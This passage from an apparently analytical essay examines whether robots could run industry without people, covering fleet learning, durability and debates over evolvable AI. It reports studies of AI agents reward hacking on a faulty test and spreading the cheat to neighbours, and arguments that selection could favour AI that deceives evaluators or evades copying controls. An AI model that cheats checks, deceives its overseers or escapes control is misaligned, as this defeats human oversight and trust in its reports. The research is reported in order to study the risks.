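|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 24 hours without a break, one kind of item | 99.4% success, no human help |
| Picking up goods and boxes (Amazon, Boston Dynamics) | Working warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | Factory, company's own figure | 99%, at human speed |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | One-hour unedited video | About 95%, four times slower than a worker |
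| Making beds, folding towels and collecting toys (Figure) | 30 homes the robot had never seen | 56% |
| Peeling an orange, turning a sock inside out and similar tasks (Physical Intelligence) | Separate training for each task | 52%, mostly 4 to 10 times slower than a person |

Robots do best in jobs where the objects and surroundings hardly change. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins and failed on about five. Its later commercial work, over 200,000 towels in three months, was just as uniform. Figure's package sorter has at least gained endurance since its one-hour video. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* that Figure 03 sorted over 100,000 packages in a livestream without human assistance.

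The most relevant result for making robots comes from CATL, a battery maker whose humanoids plug in connectors on cables that twist and sag. This is usually very hard for robots, but CATL's connectors are easy to reach. No one had yet tried using a robot for the harder job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer's case, which is cramped and hard to see into. Furniture assembly was also at an early stage. A robot at Berkeley could hold one type of plank in position, but a person had to drive the screws.

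A success rate of 99 per cent per step may still be too low for assembly. If a product takes 100 steps, a robot with that rate will complete them all without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. Robots that notice a mistake and try again can do better, but they still often need help. Amazon's warehouse robot, for example, calls a person when it can't handle an item.

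Long jobs are also difficult because the robot has to remember what it has done. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes, but many repairs, such as rebuilding an engine, take hours. Robots are getting quicker at learning short tasks, however. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Its competitor Skild AI soon announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video.

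### Bodies or control programs?

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about what limits humanoid robots. Cotra suspects it is the control program, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and the next question would be how many there are. Lee pointed to the robots' bodies, citing their limited dexterity and durability, sense of touch, battery life and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

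Remote control can show that a robot's body is good enough for a job that its own program can't yet do. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them. Physical Intelligence's staff steered a robot through 176 successful attempts at turning a sock inside out, to give the program examples to learn from. The robots then succeeded in only about half of their attempts at such tasks on their own.

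Figure's test in 30 homes also supports Cotra, because better training made the robot about six times as successful without better hands. The model that succeeded 56 per cent of the time had first learned from a large collection of recorded human behaviour. A model trained from scratch succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

But remote control also reveals problems with the robot's body. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy an operator's movements. The motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when the robot crouched. If the robot ran for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

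Bodies can also limit how well control programs learn. Many walking robots learn by trial and error, so they fall and collide a lot. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the MIT engineer Sangbae Kim explains that a robot with conventional motors breaks when it makes such mistakes. Kim helped to solve this with springier actuators, which allowed walking robots to use a learning method that had existed for a long time.

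Cotra seems to be right about what robots can do at all, since people can get much more out of the same machines. Lee has the better case on how long and how cheaply robots can do it. A robot industry without people would need robots that are capable, durable and cheap. Lee allowed for some trade-off, because cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs, for example.

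### Do robots need a human sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes a stronger claim than Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids will not learn to use their hands skilfully, however much investors spend on training them. He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's robots.

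During Cotra and Lee's debate, Clara Collier summarised Brooks's argument that people rely on a very complicated sense of touch when they handle things, and that engineers don't really have sensors that can record those signals. A robot learns from recorded data, so its training will lack what a hand feels if nobody can record it. More data of the same kind would not supply that information. A video of somebody tightening a screw, for example, shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press.

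Collier also described the usual reply, that robots can use other sensors instead. A camera can't do everything a human eye does, but self-driving cars make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Figure has tried something similar with robots that have cameras in their palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. The Decoder reports that one has picked a single pill out of a box and pushed 5 millilitres out of a syringe, results that Figure calls "early".

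Physical Intelligence's robot has even turned a key in a lock without a force sensor, though it probably trained on that particular lock. So robots can do some delicate, skilled jobs without a human's sense of touch, but these examples don't show that a robot could manage the variety of jobs in a factory or a repair shop.

People in the industry disagree about whether sensors are the problem. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Humanoid Touch And Voice Are Improving Rapidly*, Sathishkumar Balasubramanian of Siemens says suitable sensors have always existed and AI now makes it possible to use them as a person would. Sam Toba of the chip company Synaptics says in the same article that there is still very little work on real-world touch in humanoid hands. If both are right, companies have only just begun to test Brooks's objection, and the next few years should show how much of it is permanent.

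### Running time and repairs

The robots that run longest without help are usually the simplest. In 2003, Fanuc's robots ran for up to a month in a factory arranged around them. According to Rivière and Denain, wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours on a charge, and the best four-legged ones last about two. Understanding AI reports that the G1, Unitree's popular humanoid, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down. A year or two earlier, it could carry a small box for five minutes and then had to stop for at least half an hour.

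Self-driving trucks are one outdoor exception. Thousands of them haul ore in remote mines with little supervision. They matter for premise 4 because they automate one of the heaviest jobs in supplying raw materials. However, they still need maintenance, so their long runs without drivers don't show that they could run as long without mechanics.

Some faults appear only after months of use. Several of Agility's humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked perfectly once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had bent slightly over thousands of steps, so crouching disconnected a cable. To fix a new fault like this, somebody has to work out what the failures have in common, open the leg and change the design.

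Software is beginning to take over the job of diagnosing faults. Figure says its diagnostic system can find the cause of a problem in minutes. Skild's control program can keep a robot moving despite a jammed motor or a missing limb, but it doesn't repair the damage. For repairs, Figure is expanding its field service, referring faults to its engineers and organising recalls. It doesn't report that robots repair one another.

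Frequent breakdowns would not necessarily stop a population of robots that could do their own repairs. Suppose each robot works for 40 hours before it fails, and another robot needs four hours to fix it. Repairs would then take up about a tenth of the robots' working time. If each repair took 40 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else. Better repair skills could therefore partly make up for poor durability, though the robots would also need a steady supply of spare parts. So far, robots have shown little repair skill or durability.

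Lee expects companies to avoid much of this difficulty by continuing to hire people. Like Drexler, he thinks simpler machines are cheaper than humanoids for most tasks. Production figures fit this so far, since factories made about 35 times as many robot arms as humanoids in 2025. Simpler machines are also tougher and easier to repair, and a person can put the box of parts beside them, so Lee expects people to keep the last 1 to 5 per cent of many jobs. If people do 1 per cent of the work and output grows a hundredfold, the industry needs as much human labour as when people did all of it.

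Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining jobs together from one broad course of training, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. The new models that learn from a single demonstration are a step in this direction. Lee does not rule out automation reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so, if companies could put humanoids into more and more jobs without redesigning the work.

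## What would a global network add?

Cotra expects robots to learn the remaining jobs together, which requires them to share what each one learns. A network makes this possible, and could also let factories order parts from one another, exchange designs and arrange repairs.

### How a fleet learns

Fleet learning is a cycle with four steps.

1. Each robot records what its cameras saw, how its joints moved and whether it completed the task.
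2. A central computer collects the records and trains a shared control program on them, so that the program makes successful movements more often.
3. Engineers test the new version, in simulation or on a few robots.
4. Every compatible robot receives the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran a version of this cycle on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. The eight tasks included restocking shelves, making tea and packing shoes. The robots practised for four hours, and people corrected them when needed. On the four longest tasks, the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 means that a robot completed every stage unaided. The robots received an update every 50 training steps, with no separate test in between. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a bad update would do more damage in a factory.

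*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment that needed less human teaching, run by a team from Tsinghua University and the companies Infinigence AI and AgiBot (Le Fil Robotique, *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre*, 2026). People first taught the robots by demonstration and correction, then the robots learned only from their own attempts. When a robot failed, the system took the last few seconds before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared program more heavily on what the successful robots had done around those moments, so one robot's success could help correct another's mistake.

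The longest task was packing a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box. The shared program succeeded in 79.2 per cent of attempts before this stage of training, 86.7 per cent after training with 16 robots, and 98.3 per cent after training with 96. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded in 75 per cent. The team tested each version 120 times on two robots that had taken no part in the training, so the skill had transferred to new machines. On four other tasks, with fleets of 16 or 32 robots, success rates were between 93.3 and 99.2 per cent.

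Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much data as 16. Sixteen robots might have done equally well if they had practised six times as long, but the larger fleet gathered the data sooner. With only eight robots, the program became worse than it was at the start. The team suggests that eight robots may have had too few successes to cover all the ways of failing.

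People still marked each attempt as a success or failure, put the objects back, watched for danger and repaired the hardware. In the 96-robot run, the whole fleet stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

### Robots with different bodies

All 96 robots were the same model. A skill is harder to pass on to a robot with a different body, because the same command can move different arms to different places. *SPACE* (2026) reports a test with two makes of robot arm. A program trained on the first arm's raw commands never completed a cloth-handling task on the second, because the second arm didn't reach far enough. The researchers then trained the program on how the first arm's gripper had moved and added software to translate those movements into commands for the second arm. The new program succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

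Control programs can also learn to cope with unfamiliar bodies. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, trained one program on about a million simulated robot arms, each with a different body. The program then controlled a real arm that it had never trained on, and picked up an object and put it in the right place in 13 of 20 attempts. The best rival program succeeded in seven, even though it had trained on that kind of arm. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's program folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time on an industrial robot for which it had no folding data, about as well as experienced operators did on their first try. Neither rate would be good enough for a factory, but both are much higher than an untrained program would achieve.

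Data from other kinds of robot seems to help most when a robot has little data of its own. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a program trained on pooled data from 22 kinds of robot beat the original methods on four of five small sets of tasks, but it didn't beat a specialised program where data was plentiful. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that, of three kinds of robot, a humanoid with very little data gained most from the others' data. This suggests that sharing data could help new designs, which start with almost none.

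### Skills travel faster than parts

Organisms mostly inherit genes from their parents, so a useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants than the rest. Suppose one bacterium in a population of a million has a mutation that gives it 10 per cent more descendants in each generation. If its line survives the first few generations, it will need about 145 generations to make up half the population. A network can give a new skill to a million robots within one generation. People can also learn from one another within a generation, but each learner has to practise, whereas a compatible robot has the skill as soon as it installs the program.

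Hardware improvements spread much more slowly than software updates. A network can send out the design of a better motor or chip, but a factory has to make it, and a person or robot has to install it. If factories replace a fifth of the robots each year, a new motor takes five years to reach the whole fleet. When a circuit board bent in the legs of Agility's humanoids, a software update might have stopped the robots from crouching, but it could not have repaired the board. Tesla has started making Optimus, but TechRadar reports that Tesla's engineers are still changing the design to improve safety and reliability. Robots built before those changes will need new parts to benefit from them.

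New bodies are also much more likely to fail than to work. Fan and colleagues generated their simulated arms at random, within limits meant to keep them realistic. About 84 per cent of the arms bumped into themselves, and 97.5 per cent of the rest could not get into position to grasp ordinary objects. Only about one in 250 passed both checks. The simulated failures used some computing time, but a factory that had to build every arm to test it would waste nearly all its material. A shared program that can control unfamiliar arms would at least mean that the few good designs did not each need training from scratch.

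### Orders, designs and repairs

The network would also have to coordinate the factories. Suppose a robot's diagnostic software detects wear in an elbow gearbox. The software finds a spare in a warehouse, orders it and books a repair robot. The warehouse's stock falls, so the gearbox factory schedules more production and orders steel and bearings. If hundreds of robots develop the same fault, an AI engineer changes the design, and every factory that makes the gearbox downloads the new file. Businesses already exchange orders and design files electronically, though people still negotiate contracts and sort out many of the problems.

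Making chips takes far more coordination than making gearboxes, because ASML alone has so many suppliers. If a supplier's factory stops, a network can redirect orders only when another factory makes the same part, and no other factory makes the hardest parts of an EUV machine. A network also can't carry the parts, so trucks, ships and ports would have to run without people too.

### Behaviour that spreads through messages

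AI agents that coordinate factories would have to read and act on one another's work. They could pick up bad behaviors this way, even if nobody changed their programs. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions to report a task they could not complete and not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also see their teammates' submitted code. All the agents used released models with fixed weights, so nothing they read could change the models.

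| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (and nearly always rejected it) | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

These figures are all for one OpenAI model. In the large networks, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12 per cent.

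Cheating sometimes started without being planted. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The habit of cheating did not last well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other agents. But the rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

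AI agents can preserve a habit by writing it down. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that some ideas led agents to save them in memory files and pass them on, though a brief warning prevented almost all of the spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes behaviour that seems to have spread between agents outside such experiments, but the strength of the effect is unclear.

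Fleet learning might make a bad habit permanent. Suppose a robot closes the phone box without putting the charger in, and an automatic check accepts the result. The attempt would then count in training as a success for every robot to copy. In the 96-robot experiment, people judged each attempt, which gave some protection. Full automation would have to replace them with software that is at least as hard to fool. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would have lasting effects.

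### Identical programs fail together

If robots share a control program, a fault in it can affect all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. If an update stopped every robot at once, no working robot would be left to restart them.

Suppose each year a control program has a one-in-ten chance of developing a fault that stops every robot running it. A fleet that relies on one such program has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If half the robots run a second, unrelated program, and the working half can always restart the other half before the next year, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. In any year, a working robot is equally likely to stop in either fleet, but the mixed fleet usually has working robots left to restart the others.

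*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study shared failures. In the model, a group of AI systems with a mixture of behaviours can grow faster in the long run than a uniform group. Some of the systems help people, which slows their own growth, but people may restore those systems first after a failure. The model is theoretical, and the mixed group's advantage shrinks as AI systems become able to restore themselves.

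Shared updates also remove differences that selection could act on. If every robot downloads the same program each night, the download erases any odd but promising way of working that one of them has developed. The robots would still have different experiences, which are useful for training. A company could preserve some variation by sending different versions to different parts of the fleet, though some robots would then run worse versions for a while.

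Even for learning, more frequent updates aren't always better. In a test with 16 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 86.7 per cent success when the robots received a new version every 500 training steps, but 75 per cent when they received one every 100. The team suggests that the robots updated more often may have gathered too little experience with each version.

### Who maintains the network?

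A global network needs maintenance too. Ships repair broken undersea cables, crews replace poles and power lines, and technicians in data centres change failed disks, chips and cooling pumps. Machines that rely on a network must be able to make and repair all of its parts, including the chips in its equipment, so premise 3 makes premise 4 harder to meet.

The 96-robot run had 30 incidents in about seven hours. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault and nine with a hardware fault. Software restarted failed control processes while the other robots kept working, and the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its working time to faults. People still had to repair the hardware. At the same rate, a million robots would have about 45,000 incidents an hour, nearly 14,000 of them in hardware. Robots built for years of work should break down less often, but even a rate 100 times lower would mean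 more than 100 hardware faults an hour.

These robots also needed a constant network connection. Their control program ran on cloud servers, and each robot had to wait for its next movements to arrive over a single shared link. If that link had failed, all 96 robots would have stopped. Robots that carried their own copy of the program could keep working through such a failure and would miss only updates and new orders.

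### Would one site be enough?

Machines would not need a global network if a single site could make everything. NASA's lunar factory, for example, had one central computer and no other factories to communicate with. *AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) proposes a site for places such as the deep sea or another planet. (Carl Feynman's metre-wide shed, the Autofac, is a separate design.) The site would design robots in simulation, build them and send them out to explore. Their findings would improve the simulation, and the site would recycle old robots into the next generation. All the learning could therefore happen in one place. However, the site is only a proposal, and it would start with a supplied stock of materials and have its goals set by people.

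Chips are the main obstacle to making everything in one place. Thousands of specialised companies now contribute to making them, and no single site comes close to replacing them all. As long as this is true, machines will need transport between many sites and a network to coordinate it. If a much smaller set of factories could make everything, a local network would be enough.

Several self-sufficient sites with little contact might suit Darwinian evolution better than one tightly connected industry. Each site could develop its own designs, and a bad update at one would not stop the others. The sites would learn more slowly because each would have to repeat discoveries already made elsewhere. Exchanging designs occasionally could recover much of the lost speed, and each site could test new designs on a few machines before adopting them.

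## Would the machines evolve, or be redesigned?

Machines that redesigned one another on purpose might still evolve, because some designs would be copied more than others. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much this selection would matter if something intelligent were choosing the designs.

### The case for evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make the main case for worry in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

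The technical conditions for evolution are multiplication, heredity, variation and selection. Ordinary AI development already supplies most of them, as The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains. Developers copy a model, and the copy inherits its parent's weights. They then train the copy further, merge it with another model, or add an adapter, a small file that alters how the model behaves, and keep the version that does best. Promptbreeder, for example, varies the written instructions to a language model and has them compete. AutoML-Zero started from basic arithmetic and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning.

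These cases belong to the breeder scenario because people set the tests and decide what to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, a version becomes common if it gets copied often, whether because it is useful or because it takes computing power from other programs.

Tom Ray's Tierra, a digital ecosystem from around 1990, shows what can happen then. Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Some lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead, which let them shrink to 45 instructions and multiply faster. Hosts that resisted these parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Cooperating programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Spiegelman's viral strands had similarly lost their enzyme genes, because the test tube supplied the enzyme. But Ray provided the computer, the electricity and the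 first self-copying program, and the programs in Tierra didn't have to make chips.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think a breeder scenario could gradually turn into an ecosystem scenario. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that one reason is that imperfect control selects for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of ordinary unauthorised copies, but only 50 per cent of a variant that starts as one in every 10,000 copies. The variant gets through 50 times as often. If the survivors multiply and meet the same safeguard again, the variant will make up about 93 per cent of the population after three rounds.

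Another reason is that breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to keep in a field, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which a system would also need to deceive them or get around their controls. It might not need much of this ability, since the rabies virus manipulates animals far more complex than itself.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in 2023. He expected the selection pressure to come from competition among companies and among militaries. A company that gives its AI agents more freedom may beat a more careful rival, so the agents that spread may be the ones that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. This can happen without any AI escaping, because the companies themselves do the selecting. The greater worry in the PNAS paper is copying that people no longer control.

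According to The Brighter Side, they accept that people still provide all the maintenance and that companies' deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. They also suggest that evolvable AI could be a "major transition", Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith's term for rare changes such as the move from single cells to bodies with many cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that the trends they cite, such as growing complexity and AI agents that work in teams, also occur in ordinary evolution. An entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as a transition, and a robot industry that ran without people might well qualify.

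### Where would the variation come from?

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copying errors would give machines little variation to evolve from. Hintze tried to get around this with very small language models, the largest of which had about 1.2 million parameters. Each model had memorized the text of a program for building and training a new model. The new model was trained on that same text, so the text did both jobs of von Neumann's description. To reproduce, a model wrote out the text from memory, and the computer ran it in a sealed environment.

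The models sometimes got a character wrong, and these errors were the mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because almost any change to a program breaks it. Hintze then added about 1,000 characters of comments, which computers ignore. One model with an error in a comment could still reproduce, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. Von Neumann had expected that some errors would prevent reproduction and that others would be inherited.

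Selection improved these replicators, but it also lowers mutation rates. A language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero, and then it stops evolving. Teaching an offspring also takes billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and days of computing, which Hintze considers infeasible for large models at present.

A robot factory could also copy robots exactly by working from a stored design and checking the file each time. Lasting differences would then come mainly from what the robots learned and from deliberate redesign. The robots from a well-run factory would therefore probably not evolve much unless a person or an AI system kept changing the design.

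### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks, that deliberate changes of this kind make evolution less Darwinian. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Bacteria in a puddle are a clear case, because their mutations arise blindly and their surroundings determine which ones persist. AI development is less Darwinian because people plan the changes and decide what to keep.

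Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Since breeders can select for docility, even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish machines. For example, there are about 1.5 billion docile cattle, largely because people find them useful, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

The companies Hendrycks describes are breeders too, and which traits they select depends largely on what their customers can see. Buyers will probably complain about a robot that ignores an order to stop, and the maker will change it. But if an AI agent gets results by deceiving a third party, its buyer may never find out, or may not mind.

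Full automation raises a further difficulty, because a breeder with foresight doesn't have to be human. If AI systems designed the robots and decided which to build, they could select robots that obey AI systems. The robots might then be as docile as cattle but of no use to people. Boudry and Friederich's argument would still explain why the robots need not be selfish towards their designers, but it would give people no reason to trust the designers.

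Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", competing and reproducing without human supervision.

### The exchange in PNAS

The PNAS paper criticised Boudry and Friederich, and Boudry soon replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He equated the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. He argued that many of the paper's examples, including methods from cutting-edge AI development, are domesticated evolution, since people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he condensed these arguments into a commentary for PNAS.

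Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but thinks they overstated how close it is. They replied in July 2026.

They began with the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which includes the collapse of society. This is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the danger is near, which Boudry had questioned. Somebody also still has to estimate how likely the damage is to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

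The PNAS paper's point about testing is stronger. As AI systems grow more complex, people have to judge them by their behaviour, much as a breeder judges a dog, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million tasks has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. Boudry's breeders could therefore select a system that obeys in every test but later fails catastrophically. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could make this less likely, and the paper calls for more of it.

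Boudry had also suggested that deception in AI comes from training rather than evolution. Müller and colleagues answered that deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it comes from. The systems could use that leverage to gain new abilities, perhaps including the ability to make copies that vary and pass on their differences, which would make the ecosystem scenario possible. Müller and colleagues are right that the origin of deception matters little here. But each step in their argument is only a possibility, and they don't estimate how likely any step is.

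On timing, they point out that AI software has already copied itself in experiments, although copying software creates no new hardware. They accept that this ability did not evolve.

The last disagreement was about the paper's reference to a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Its authors agreed with Boudry that the virus behind Covid-19 had evolved in animals, in an ecosystem scenario, before it reached people, while AI may be only at its first steps. They had meant that experts already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. The analogy supports early regulation, but it doesn't help predict when the threat will arrive. For now, Boudry's description of AI fits the facts better, because people still make every chip and decide which AI systems run on nearly all the world's computers.

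### Controls on copying

The PNAS paper's main recommendation is that people keep central control of AI reproduction, and HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this control has to be "absolute and complete". That demand is understandable given what imperfect control would select for, according to the paper, but it is hard to see how anyone could achieve such control over software. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download and alter them, which the paper cites as one way an ecosystem scenario could begin.

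Their other proposals are more modest. People would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests would penalize deception.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators first need a way to tell when such controls should apply. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would check a model, together with its tools, memory and connections, for five properties. They wrote mainly about software, and the last column of this table applies their list to a hypothetical robot industry.

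| Property | In AI software | In a robot industry |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without people | An agent starts new copies of itself | A factory builds a second factory that nobody ordered |
| Lasting inheritance | New copies keep the old one's instructions, memories or tools | New robots receive the last generation's designs and skills |
| Variation | An agent rewrites its code or merges with another model | An AI engineer changes a gearbox |
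| Selection | Test scores, sales or evasion of controls decide which versions last | Factories build more of the robots that break down least |
| Access to the outside world | The agent can use browsers, cloud servers or robots | The industry can use mines, power stations and ports |

Robot makers, like car makers, already have inheritance, variation and selection. But people still have to do much of the copying, and they run most of the mines and ports.

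Under the proposal, developers of high-impact systems would record the lineage of instructions, memories, tools and merged models. They could not release an agent that rents its own cloud servers or deploys itself unsupervised. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and shutdown tests would check whether it still accepted correction in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are fairly clear, but Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property a system must have before they apply, so regulators would have to set the thresholds.

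### Long-run success

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, tried to bring redesign into the mathematics of natural selection. The standard theory starts from a result R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Without mutations, a population's average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half the population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5.

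This result does not hold once designs mutate, because most mutations are harmful. A very good but fragile design can lose to a worse one that tolerates changes. Under one of Harris's formulas, applied to two traits, a design with a peak fitness of 10 loses to one with a peak of 5 if a typical mutation is as large as the first design can tolerate and the second can vary ten times as much for the same relative loss of fitness.

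Self-designing AI departs even further from Fisher's case, because an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore models AI designs as a tree that branches forever. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. People act as breeders by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

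Immediate fitness is a poor guide to long-term success in this model. Suppose design A leaves 3 copies, each of which leaves 1 in every later generation, while design B and its descendants always leave 2. After one generation, A is ahead by 3 to 2. After three generations, A has 3 descendants and B has 8, and after ten, A still has 3 and B has 1,024.

Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", the average growth factor per generation over a very long time. After *s* generations, this average is the *s*-th root of the number of descendants. For B it is always 2. For A it is 3 after one generation, about 1.44 after three and about 1.12 after ten, and it keeps falling towards 1. A group of designs with a reliably higher exponent than all the rest eventually takes over the population, however badly it starts.

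The machines would not necessarily keep getting fitter. If each AI designs only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, average fitness falls and there are no fitter alternatives to select. Harris proves that average fitness will rise to the highest reachable value under two conditions.

- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever makes more locked copies.

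The locked copies preserve good designs. If a good design appears once and all its other descendants fail, its locked line keeps growing at the old rate. If that line grows 1.9-fold in each generation and everything else grows 1.8-fold, its size relative to the rest will increase more than 200-fold over 100 generations.

A weaker condition is that every program has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only a minimum for long-run average growth, and fitness can still rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can keep returning as a large share of the total, even with locking.

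The limit on fitness is plausible for robots because factories and materials are finite. Locking is harder for robots than for software. A factory can store an old design forever, but it can build the old robot only as long as it can get the parts. Some suppliers have already stopped making parts for ASML's 30-year-old lithography machines.

Harris's result on deception applies when people judge the programs. Suppose a program earns up to 10 points of fitness for real ability and up to 5 for making evaluators think it is better than it is. It can reach the highest total, 15, only by getting full points for both. Under the two conditions above, the population moves towards that total, so it becomes very able and very deceptive. This happens even though people control all the computing power, which supports the PNAS paper's warning that breeding can go wrong.

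The result assumes that deception always adds to fitness and does not affect a program's ability to design capable successors. If evaluators caught most deceivers and stopped running them, deception would lower fitness, and selection would work against it. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different programs.

Harris suggests that judging programs only by objective tests could reduce selection for programs that deceive their evaluators. Programs could still exploit the tests themselves, as some agents in Vaid's experiments did. Objective tests would also help little if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a few dangerous programs can remain even as average fitness approaches its maximum.

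### Evolved circuits and robots

Engineers have tried blind variation and selection on real hardware since the 1990s. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on an FPGA, the kind of rearrangeable chip that Architect Labs later used to test Redwood. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one, using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. A computer began with 50 random arrangements, loaded each onto the chip, played it the tones and scored its output. It then bred new arrangements from the better ones. The process took about 5,000 generations, over two to three weeks.

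The circuit worked, using fewer than half of the cells. A few cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson disabled them, so it evidently relied on some physical effect in that piece of silicon. It also worked less well on another part of the chip, or when the temperature changed much. Thompson had tested it in only one place during selection, whereas a human engineer would have designed a circuit to work on any chip of that type. He later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures to get sturdier circuits.

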